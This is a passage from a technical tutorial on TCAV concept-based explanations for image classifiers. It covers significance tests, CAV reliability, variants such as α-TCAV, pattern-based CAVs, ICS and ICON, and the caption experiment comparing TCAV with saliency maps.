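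$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

TCAV discards the concept for that layer unless a significance test rejects the hypothesis that the score is 0.5. The test is two-sided because a score well below 0.5 is also informative. Such a score means moving towards the concept usually lowers the class score.

The TCAV paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, $m$. It uses $m = 2$, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. A user who tries 20 concepts in five layers runs 100 tests, and would expect about five false positives at 0.05 if none of the concepts mattered. The corrected threshold for 100 tests would be 0.0005.

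In GoogLeNet, the test removed some misleading results. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept.

Passing the test shows that the average score differs reliably from 0.5, but the difference may be small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 0.531 over 500 runs passes at a threshold of 0.025. The test also covers only the variation between random sets. It would not detect whether a different collection of striped pictures would produce a different score, or whether the zebra photographs were unusual. With 50 zebra photographs, a score of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.11 from the choice of photographs alone.

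The published test compares a concept's scores with a fixed value of 0.5, but Schrouff and colleagues found that the released code compares them with the scores of random CAVs. Li also describes the code's version and recommends at least ten random sets. To make a random CAV, the user replaces the concept set with a random set. Swapping the two random sets would reverse the CAV and turn a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so random scores should average about 0.5, but they can vary widely.

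Captum's tutorial uses a weaker comparison. It pairs "striped" with four random sets and compares the four "striped" scores with the four scores for the random sets in the same pairs. But the direction towards the random pictures is the reverse of the direction towards stripes, so the two scores in each pair add up to 1. The test therefore counts every result twice, which makes the p-value too small. Comparing the "striped" scores with scores from pairs of random sets would be fairer, and the tutorial computes some of these.

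Pfau and colleagues found that irrelevant concepts can pass even a correctly run t-test. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that adding random pictures doesn't always make the score more stable.

### Why the classifier's accuracy matters

The CAV represents stripes only if the linear classifier can recognise stripes in pictures it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on the training pictures is almost no evidence of this. A layer with 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 values gives 100,352 numbers per picture. With so many numbers, a linear classifier can almost always separate 240 pictures perfectly, even if the two groups were chosen at random.

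Users should therefore set aside some pictures from both sets and report the classifier's accuracy on them. If the two groups are the same size, guessing gives 50%. Nicolson and colleagues put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80% to 95%. Accuracy can mislead if the groups are unequal. For example, when 90% of the pictures are random, a classifier that never detects the concept is right 90% of the time.

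Kim and colleagues also use this accuracy to estimate where in the network a concept becomes available. In their tests, classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people were more accurate in the later layers.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classifier's accuracy, which shows whether the layer encodes the concept, from the derivatives, which show whether the prediction uses it. Users can easily confuse these two questions, but a network may encode the colour of a wall without using it to recognise zebras. If the accuracy is near 50%, however, the derivatives measure sensitivity to a direction that has little to do with the concept.

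An experiment by Schrouff and colleagues shows why readers need both the classifier's accuracy and the TCAV score. For the class "basketball", they tested concepts for perceived gender and perceived race. The classifier for gender was 94% accurate and the one for race was 75% accurate, but the TCAV scores were 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race. Someone who saw only the scores would think that race had the stronger result, although its CAV was much less reliable.

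They also propose testing whether the classifier's accuracy could be due to chance. They resample the pictures 100 times and, for each sample, train ten more classifiers with the "concept" and "random" labels shuffled. They accept the CAV only if fewer than 5% of these classifiers do as well on new pictures as the real one.

Even a highly accurate classifier may have learned something that merely accompanies the concept, so its CAV may not represent the concept it is named after. One way to check is to sort new pictures by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures showed suits and ties.

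### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Pictures of brown hair and black hair both differ from random pictures by containing hair, so both CAVs may point mainly towards hair. To compare the colours, the user trains the classifier on brown hair against black hair instead of random pictures, which gives a relative CAV. To compare several concepts, the user trains a classifier on each one against all the others, such as stripes against a mixture of dots and mesh. Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs of this type for many of their results, including those for zebras.

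A relative CAV points towards one concept and away from another. If the zebra score rises along the direction from dots to stripes, the network may treat stripes as evidence for a zebra or dots as evidence against one. The TCAV score doesn't show which, so a report should always name the comparison set.

Relative CAVs can also remove an unwanted feature. If all the striped pictures happen to show T-shirts, LIT recommends comparing them with pictures of plain T-shirts. Its tutorial does something similar with a classifier that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive. The user takes every sentence containing "actor", copies it with "actress" instead, and trains a relative CAV on the two sets. Since the sentences are otherwise identical, the comparison isolates the change of word, which had no significant effect on the "positive" class in this example.

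### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Suppose the maps for several zebra photographs highlight the animals' flanks, and someone concludes that the network recognises zebras by their stripes. The maps are not enough to support this conclusion, because they cover only a few photographs and not the whole class, and because the network might be using something else about the flank, such as its shape or its black-and-white contrast.

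To test the conclusion, the user collects pictures of striped things other than zebras, such as fabric and wallpaper. Zebra photographs would bring the rest of the animal into the concept. The user also makes concept sets for the rival explanations, such as horses and black-and-white objects without stripes, and decides in advance which scores would count against stripes. The two methods cover different things:

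| | TCAV score | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | A whole class | One picture |
| Evidence considered | One named concept | Every pixel |
| Part of the network | One layer | Usually the whole network, from pixels to output |
| What it leaves open | Where the concept appears | Which feature of the highlighted area matters |

A high score for "striped" supports the claim that the class is sensitive to stripes. It doesn't confirm that the network used the stripes on the flank in a particular photograph, or rule out that it used other evidence. When Schrouff and colleagues tested an EfficientNet, another image classifier, the concept "horse" also had a high score for the zebra class, which a test of stripes alone would have missed.

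The answer also applies only to the network and layer tested. In the last layer of the EfficientNet, "zigzagged" had a score of 0.0002, so moving towards zigzags almost always lowered the network's output for "zebra". In Li's example, which comes from a different network and layer, "zigzagged" passed the significance test, and Li concludes that it helps the network identify zebras.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade it by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, and these signs served as the concepts. For level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level had high TCAV scores, and a sign they don't use to diagnose it had a low score.

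For level 1, the scores partly disagreed with medical practice, because a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level scored fairly high. The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want to tell it to give the aneurysm less weight at level 1.

This shows how TCAV can give an expert something specific to question, but the score doesn't explain the network's mistakes. The score means that moving towards the aneurysm concept tends to raise the level 1 logit. To push a picture from level 1 to level 2, the same move would have to raise the level 2 logit by more. Comparing the two TCAV scores couldn't establish that, because each score depends on how often the logit rises, not by how much. The user would need the derivative of the difference between the two logits along the concept direction.

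### Scores for single pictures

A TCAV score describes a whole class, so it can't show a doctor whether a concept mattered for one patient. The derivative for a single picture may not show this either, because it describes only the effect of a small change. In one test by Pfau and colleagues, these derivatives predicted the effect of changing a picture's contrast no better than chance.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore combine TCAV with Integrated Gradients, in a method called Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). Let $a$ be the picture's activations and $a'$ the activations for a reference, such as a black image. Then

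$$\mathrm{ICS} = (a-a')\cdot v \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\cdot v \; dt$$

The part before the integral is the distance between the picture and the reference along the CAV. The integral is the average derivative along the CAV on the way from the reference to the picture. To score a whole class, Schrouff and colleagues average the ICS values, so the score depends on their size as well as their sign.

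The reference can also be the picture's own activations moved back along the CAV by some distance $\lambda$, so that $a' = a - \lambda v$. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathrm{ICS} = h_{l,k}(a) - h_{l,k}(a')$$

This is an ablation test inside the network. It removes some of the concept from the activations and measures the change in the class output. As with pixel ablation, the result depends on what replaces the removed part, and the altered activations may be out-of-distribution.

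Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on pictures of red or green bars, using a network trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. Colour was unrelated to orientation in the data, and the network classified every test picture correctly. Ordinary TCAV still found colour significant in two of the three layers. ICS gave colour scores close to 0 in their examples, while orientation scored about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. TCAV may have correctly detected a slight sensitivity to colour, but its score did not show how slight it was.

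In three zebra photographs, the ICS score for "striped" was higher when the animal was close to the camera, and the score for "horse" was higher when it was far away. This is plausible, but Schrouff and colleagues describe the photographs as cherry-picked. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) also notes that combining TCAV with Integrated Gradients, as ICS does, still doesn't show where the concept is in the picture.

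Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those who saw scores for the whole class were right 65% of the time. A third group, who saw scores for both the class and the individual picture, were right 82% of the time.

The improvement is large, but participants may have inferred the answer from the picture scores alone. These scores measure how the concepts changed the network's zebra output, so they can all be close to zero when that output is low. In one example, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every concept scored zero and the network didn't answer "zebra". A participant could have learned to answer "no" whenever the scores were near zero, without learning anything about stripes. Colin and colleagues avoided this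 problem in their study by hiding the maps during the test.

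## How a TCAV score can be wrong

Scores for single pictures and for whole classes both depend on the CAV, so any fault in the CAV affects both. The fault can come from the concept pictures, the random pictures, the way the user calculates the direction or the choice of layer. Even a correct CAV can mislead if the network responds differently to small and large changes. Many of these faults are hard to notice because the scores stay the same when the user repeats the analysis.

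### Concept pictures from different sources

The choice of concept pictures can change the CAV almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues trained CAVs for a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They used the same 32 concepts with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The linear classifiers detected the concepts well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Guessing would give 50% on either.

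Yet the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them averaged below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock".

This experiment compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores. Two CAVs at right angles can both raise a class score, so some scores might agree despite the low cosines. But two other concept methods gave different explanations when the collection changed. One predicted the network's answers from the concept labels. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, and by plaything and road when it used Pascal. The other names the concept each unit of the network responds to, and it gave 60 of 123 units very different names on the two collections.

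Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the make-up of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. They recommend using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. A user can also build a second concept set from another source and compare the two TCAV scores. If the scores disagree, the result depends on the choice of pictures, so the user shouldn't attribute it to the concept.

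Some concepts are also harder for a network to detect than the class they are meant to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first detects the toilet and then uses it to recognise the bathroom, which is implausible if the network detects bathrooms more reliably than toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well concepts and classes can be detected, using average precision adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. For a collection of bird pictures, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. All five of the main concepts that one method used to explain "bathroom" were harder to detect than "bathroom" itself.

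The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the scene network was trained on them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of another network's features. A network might also make partial use of a concept that it detects badly. Even so, a classifier that can't detect the concept gives an unreliable CAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easy to learn, which they say is necessary for a correct explanation but doesn't guarantee one.

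### Random pictures and borderline derivatives

Repeating the analysis with new random examples may give a different score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples per CAV. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-language models agreed with this. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling, even though the CAV kept getting more precise.

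The cause is that TCAV counts signs. Schnoor and colleagues treat the derivative for one picture as a true value $\mu$ plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is now the number of pictures used to train the CAV. The chance that the derivative comes out positive is then

$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu = 0.05\sigma$, this chance is 69% with 100 pictures and almost 100% with 10,000. If $\mu = 0$, it is 50% however many pictures the user collects. All the pictures in a class also share the same CAV, so a small shift in the CAV can change many signs at once, and the changes don't average out.

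One remedy is to keep the sign count and average it over several runs, each with its own modest set of random pictures. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average is $1/s$ of the variance of a single run's count. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends this for getting a stable score, and a single large random set for getting a stable CAV.

Schnoor and colleagues instead replace the sign count with a smooth function, in a method called α-TCAV. For a class with $n$ pictures, the score becomes

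$$\mathrm{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the derivative for picture $i$, and $\tau_i$ is how much that derivative would typically vary if the user trained the CAV on a new sample of pictures. A larger $\kappa$ makes the function rise more sharply from 0 to 1, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score. With $\kappa = 1$, each picture contributes the estimated probability that its true derivative is positive. A picture with $S_i = \tau_i/2$ then contributes 0.69 instead of 1, and one with $S_i = -\tau_i/2$ contributes 0.31 instead of 0.

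The two remedies use a fixed number of pictures differently. Suppose $\mu = 0.1\sigma$ and the user has 400 pictures. A single CAV trained on all of them gives a positive derivative 98% of the time. Each of five CAVs trained on 80 pictures does so only 81% of the time, because it is noisier. Averaging the five therefore makes the score steadier but pulls it towards 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on every picture and using the smooth function to account for the uncertainty. They show that, under their assumptions, setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same average score as $s$ separate runs, with no more variance.

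They tested this on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, retraining the CAVs 250 times in each setting. Ordinary TCAV varied the most of the methods, but the smooth versions ranked the concepts in nearly the same order as the versions they replaced. The benefit of the smooth versions is therefore a better idea of how certain a score is. With $\kappa = 1$, the score still doesn't measure how strongly a concept influences the output, since a tiny derivative contributes almost 1 if the user measures it precisely enough.

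### The direction that separates the pictures

Estimating a CAV more precisely doesn't help if it points in the wrong direction. The linear classifier is trained to separate concept pictures from other pictures, and the direction that best separates them can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise:

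$$x_1 = c + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $c$ is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the rest. If the noise is large, $x_1$ alone predicts the concept poorly. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $c$, so the classifier learns the weights $(1, -1)$ and separates the pictures perfectly. Scaled to length 1, the CAV is $(0.71, -0.71)$. Adding the concept to a picture changes only $x_1$, so the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$.

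Now suppose the class logit is simply $x_2$, which gives a gradient of $(0, 1)$. The true sensitivity to the concept is

$$(0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0$$

while the derivative along the CAV is

$$(0,1)\cdot(0.71,-0.71) = -0.71$$

The derivative is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0. A user would conclude that the concept consistently counts against the class, although the network ignores the concept. Testing the classifier on new pictures would not reveal the mistake, because its accuracy would be 100%.

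Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this fault in *Navigating Neural Space* with a similar model in two dimensions that was insensitive to the concept by design. When they rotated the direction of the noise, the sensitivity measured with an ordinary CAV changed with the angle, although it should have stayed at 0.

Their remedy is to ask how the activations change with the concept, instead of how to predict the concept from the activations. If $a$ is the activations and $t$ is the concept label, the pattern-based CAV is

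$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For a concept that is either present or absent, this vector points from the average activations of the other pictures to the average activations of the concept pictures. In the example, the averages differ by $(1, 0)$, so the derivative is correctly 0. The calculation needs no classifier, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* cites an estimate that it is about 46 times faster than the usual method.

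To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and changed one body part on computer-generated birds. The difference in activations within a pair gives the concept's true direction for that picture. The pattern-based CAV was closer to this direction than the ordinary CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. But the ordinary CAV was better at detecting whether a picture contained the concept. It therefore makes sense to use a linear classifier to test whether a layer encodes a concept, and the difference of averages to test whether the class score responds to it.

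Pahde and colleagues also tested TCAV scores on the birds, which came from a synthetic dataset called FunnyBirds. They defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as the wings or beak, and chose the other parts at random. A network can recognise the classes only by using the defining parts, so the TCAV scores for those parts should differ from 0.5. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier gave scores closer to 0.5. On ResNet18, all the CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

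The ResNet18 result may be weak evidence about the CAVs. Little more than averaging and one linear step lies between that network's last convolutional layer and the logits, and as the previous section explained, even a random CAV scores 0 or 1 when only a linear step remains. The test also measured the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a score of 0 for the wings of a class defined by its wings would count as a success. And because the test covered only concepts that the networks had to use, it couldn't reveal false positives. The evidence that pattern-based CAVs avoid false positives comes from the two-dimensional model.

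A separate experiment gives this some support. Pahde and colleagues trained networks to rely on timestamps in skin photographs, then fine-tuned them to ignore the CAV's direction. When every test picture had a timestamp, fine-tuning raised ResNet18's accuracy from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based CAV, and to 59% with a CAV from the usual kind of classifier. The pattern-based CAV evidently captured more of what the network was using. But on pictures without timestamps, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based CAV and to 82% with the ordinary one, so the fine-tuning probably also removed some useful information.

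The two kinds of CAV may not always differ much. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that different methods of calculating CAVs gave very similar results. Since the difference of averages takes little computation, a user can calculate both kinds of CAV and check whether their TCAV scores agree.

### What the significance test can detect

The significance test can detect a score that differs from 0.5 only because the random pictures were unusual, since such a score would change in runs with different random pictures.

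In the two-activation example, every run gives nearly the same CAV, because cancelling the noise is the best way to separate the pictures whichever random set the user draws. The score is 0 every time, so the result is highly significant under the test. More runs or larger random sets only make the wrong answer look more certain. The test measures how much the score varies, and a score can be stable because the classifier makes the same mistake every time.

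The test can fail even with a pattern-based CAV, because the usual procedure draws new random pictures for each run but keeps the same concept pictures. Suppose the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 1 and the user has 50 concept pictures. Their average noise won't be exactly 0, and it will typically be about 0.14 above or below. If it happens to be 0.14 above, the CAV tilts slightly towards $x_2$ in most runs:

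| Random pictures per run | Average TCAV score | Correct average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

The tilt is tiny, but the sign count doesn't depend on its size. With 50 random pictures per run and 500 runs, about nine in ten concept sets of this kind would pass the test, even though the network doesn't use the concept. This may help explain why Pfau and colleagues saw irrelevant concepts pass. Using a new set of concept pictures for each run would solve the problem, but few users have enough pictures. A check that needs fewer pictures is to repeat the analysis with a few independently collected concept sets. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept pictures as a random sample too, so α-TCAV can include this uncertainty in $\tau_i$.

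Neither approach corrects a bias that all the concept pictures share. In the bird experiment, some attributes were more common in certain species, so a CAV for such an attribute partly represented the species. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with a reference that gave each species equal weight. For some of the smooth methods, the error against this reference rose slightly as the number of pictures increased, because the random variation shrank and the bias remained. Someone who controls the pictures or the network can also produce a misleading TCAV score on purpose.

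### Layers, related concepts and position in the picture

A score describes one layer, and users may get different answers from different layers. Nicolson and colleagues examined when two CAVs for the same concept can mean the same thing to the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of an earlier layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later one. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

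$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

A single ReLU is enough to make this impossible. Suppose $f(a) = \max(0, a)$ and $v_1 = 1$. Adding $v_1$ to $a_1 = 2$ raises the later activation by 1, but adding it to $a_1 = -2$ has no effect. Since $v_2$ can't equal both 1 and 0, the two layers can't have consistent CAVs.

A difference in scores between layers therefore doesn't prove a mistake, but someone who tests several layers and reports only one can pick the layer that gives the answer they want. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs for several layers. The report should include the scores for every layer tested, and a claim about the whole network needs similar scores in most of the layers where the classifier can detect the concept.

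A CAV may also represent more than the concept it is named after. If many of the striped pictures are red, the CAV for "striped" may point partly towards red. Nicolson and colleagues call "striped" entangled with "red" if pictures of red things align more closely with the "striped" CAV than other pictures do. The TCAV score for "striped" then includes some of the network's response to red.

To look for entanglement, the user makes CAVs for related concepts and tabulates the cosine similarity of every pair. The user should write down beforehand which pairs ought to be similar. "Striped" and "zigzagged" might reasonably be similar, but a high cosine between "striped" and "red" suggests that there is a problem with the pictures or that the network represents the two together. When Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a skin cancer classifier, entangled concepts made the explanations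 uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of comparison pictures could substantially change what a CAV meant.

An object's position in the picture can cause a similar fault. In a convolutional layer, the CAV has separate weights for each place in the grid of activations. If the striped object is always on the left in the concept pictures, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues showed this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes that let them control where the stripes appeared. They recommend displaying how the CAV depends on position. One way is to draw the size of its weights at each place in the grid. If the weights are much larger on one side, the user can add mirrored copies of the concept pictures and train the CAV again.

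The same effect can be useful, because a user can make one CAV for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right, then test whether stripes affect the model's prediction of a class wherever they appear. Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed published uses of CAVs and listed nine papers that could have benefited from checking for entanglement and eight from checking for effects of position.

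### Concepts that occur together

Entanglement often arises because two concepts tend to appear in the same pictures. TCAV can then attribute the effect of one concept to another that the network ignores. Suppose a skin cancer classifier has one activation that represents a timestamp and another that represents the dark circular border left by a microscope lens, and the logit depends only on the border activation. If 80% of the timestamp pictures have the border, but only 10% of the comparison pictures do, the average activations differ by $(1, 0.7)$. The pattern-based CAV therefore points partly towards the border, and the timestamp gets a positive derivative.

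The classifier does better here. The first activation identifies timestamps perfectly, so a classifier that keeps the two groups as far apart as possible can ignore the border. This is the reverse of what happened with shared noise:

| | Shared noise | Companion concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's own direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| CAV from a linear classifier | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Derivative (correct value 0) | −0.71 | 0 |
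| Pattern-based CAV | (1, 0) | (0.82, 0.57) |
| Derivative (correct value 0) | 0 | 0.57 |

Neither method is reliable in general. A real network rarely has an activation that identifies the concept perfectly, so the classifier would probably use the border too. The most direct remedy is to choose the pictures so that the border is equally common in both groups. This makes both CAVs correct in this example, but the user has to know about the border in advance.

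Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found this kind of error in a skin cancer classifier. They trained VGG-16 only on pictures without the microscope border, then tested it on datasets where they had added the border to some melanoma pictures. The correlation between border and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network couldn't have learned to use the border as a shortcut, yet TCAV scores from both kinds of CAV remained high.

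In a second test, they used a network that did rely on the border and checked whether it also relied on timestamps, which it had never seen. They converted each method's results into shares of the total for 18 concepts and classes. An equal share would be about 6%, but the correct share for timestamps was 0. With pattern-based CAVs, the timestamps' share was about 9%. With ordinary CAVs, it ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the test dataset.

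ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, gave timestamps and borders less than 1% in these tests. It considers all the concepts together and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. The user supplies a set of pictures labelled with every concept and with the correct class. ICON first looks for combinations of these labels that vary together with combinations of the activations. Within each combination, the concept with the largest weight gets credit for all the variation it can explain, and every later concept gets credit only for what it adds. The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1:

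$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \text{unexplained share} = 1$$

For example, suppose an activation follows concept A exactly, and concept B has a correlation of 0.8 with A. On its own, B appears to explain 64% of the variation, because $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Once we account for A, B explains no additional variation and scores 0.

Rane and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew how much each concept influenced the activations. They trained 90 networks on synthetic pictures and labelled the pictures with up to 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the networks. In the last two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output itself, an established statistical measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison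 is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because the correct answers were shares of variation, which TCAV doesn't estimate.

ICON also measures something different from TCAV. A concept can account for much of the variation in an early layer but have no effect on the output, as the microscope border did in the network that hadn't been trained on it. Users therefore need to follow each concept through the layers to the logits. When the network had learned the shortcut, the border remained important through to the logits, where its share rose to 43% in the network trained with it in 90% of melanoma pictures.

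ICON gives shared variation to the strongest concept, a convention that can be wrong. If two concepts always occur together, no calculation on those pictures can show which one the network uses, but ICON may still give most of the credit to one of them. It also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, and it can't identify a concept that the user left out. A large unexplained share shows only that the supplied concepts don't linearly account for the activations.

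Rane and colleagues recommend checking ICON's findings with other tests, as they did for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON's results suggested that the network was relying mainly on the person's sex. When the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop supports ICON's results, but the new sample was smaller, which may also have lowered accuracy, and the accuracy of a retrained network can't prove what the original one used.

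### Small changes and large ones

Even with the right CAV, the derivative describes only a very small step. Suppose the class logit depends on the position $a$ along the CAV as $h(a) = a - a^2$, and a picture is at $a = 0.4$. The derivative there is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so TCAV counts the picture as evidence that the concept raises the logit. But a full step of 1 along the CAV changes the logit from 0.24 to −0.56. If adding the concept to a picture typically moves the activations that far, the concept lowers the logit and TCAV gives the wrong sign.

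The method that Pfau and colleagues propose, RCAV, therefore takes a step of finite length along the CAV and compares the network's output before and after. For a step of length $\lambda$, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta = h_{l,k}(a + \lambda v) - h_{l,k}(a)$$

This can reveal effects that the derivative misses, but the result depends on the step length $\lambda$. A very short step gives the same sign as the derivative, and a very long step may produce activations unlike those of any real picture. Nicolson and colleagues scale their steps to the average size of the layer's activations. Another reasonable guide is the distance along the CAV between the average concept picture and the average comparison picture. The user should try several lengths up to that distance and report whether the sign changes.

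The direction of the step also matters. Where the class score has levelled off, a step forwards doesn't change it, but a step backwards, like the one ICS can take, may lower it a lot.

Finite steps don't correct a wrong CAV. In the example with shared noise, a step of length 1 along $(0.71, -0.71)$ lowers $x_2$ by 0.71, so the class logit falls as the derivative predicted. To detect that error, the user needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, like the ones with and without timestamps. The difference in the network's output within each pair shows the concept's effect without a CAV.

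Kumar and colleagues (CVPR 2026) studied how to measure the faithfulness of concept explanations. They examined unsupervised methods, which find their own concepts in a network's activations, and how well those concepts together can reproduce the network's outputs. TCAV tests concepts chosen by the user, one at a time, so it doesn't offer a set of concepts that should reproduce the outputs. An unsupervised method's faithfulness score is therefore not evidence for or against a particular TCAV score.

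## Comparing the checks on models with a known answer

When checks give conflicting results, researchers can decide which to trust by trying them on a network whose basis for its predictions they already know. For example, when Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they used feature ablation to establish what their networks relied on, then examined whether TCAV and visual inspection led to the same answer.

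### The caption experiment

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" describes a test using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. A noise level, $p$, set the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption. At $p = 0$, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At $p = 0.3$, about three in ten pictures had a random word instead, such as "rabbit". Four networks were trained, each at a different noise level. At $p = 0$, a network could get the right answer from the picture, the caption or both. At $p = 1$, the captions were useless, so it could learn only from the picture.

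They then tested each network on pictures without captions. They took high accuracy to mean that the network relied on the picture, and a drop in accuracy to mean that it relied on the caption. They call this an approximate ground truth.

The TCAV test used an image CAV made from each class's pictures and a caption CAV made from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and the image concept had a high score for cabs. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose with the noise level.

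For visual inspection, 50 people recruited online looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map method. In each task, the person looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and from 1 to 5 how confident they were in their answers.

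People rated the right concept higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, either the two ratings didn't differ significantly or people rated the wrong concept higher. They were also very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### How certain the known answer is

The caption-free test shows whether the picture is enough for a correct answer, but not whether it mattered more than the caption. Suppose a network gives "cab" 2 points for a picture of a cab and 5 points for the word "cab", and treats the other classes the same way. Without captions, "cab" still scores 2 on a picture of a cab and the other classes score 0, so accuracy stays at 100%. Yet the caption contributes more when both are present, and the network would label a cab captioned "cucumber" as a cucumber. TCAV wouldn't reveal the difference, because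 both concepts raise the cab score for every picture, so both get a TCAV score of 1. Testing the networks on mismatched captions would have been more informative, because each label would have shown whether the picture or the caption had more influence.

This problem doesn't affect the network trained with 100% noise, because its captions carried no information about the class. People looking at that network's maps for cabs still saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption, so the maps, or people's reading of them, did fail in this case.

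It is harder to say which of the two failed. Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores directly with the accuracy, but they judged the maps by people's ratings. People may notice writing in a picture and overrate its importance whatever the map shows. It would have been fairer to measure how much of each map's importance fell inside the caption, whose position the researchers knew, or to ask people to interpret the TCAV scores too.

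Fifty people did six tasks each, so the 52% figure is based on 300 answers and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, even if the answers are independent. The average also obscures that each kind of map conveyed the right answer in some conditions, but the two never did so in the same condition. A user would have had no way to know which to believe. Both methods rely on gradients of individual pixels, so the result may not apply to Grad-CAM.

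The researchers were testing their own method, and they gave it the two concepts they had planted. The raters had the same two options, so the comparison was fair to the maps, but the task was easier than a real one. A user who never thought of captions wouldn't collect examples of them, and TCAV would give no score for captions.

### Shortcuts the examiner doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues study this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told the engineer to look for one.

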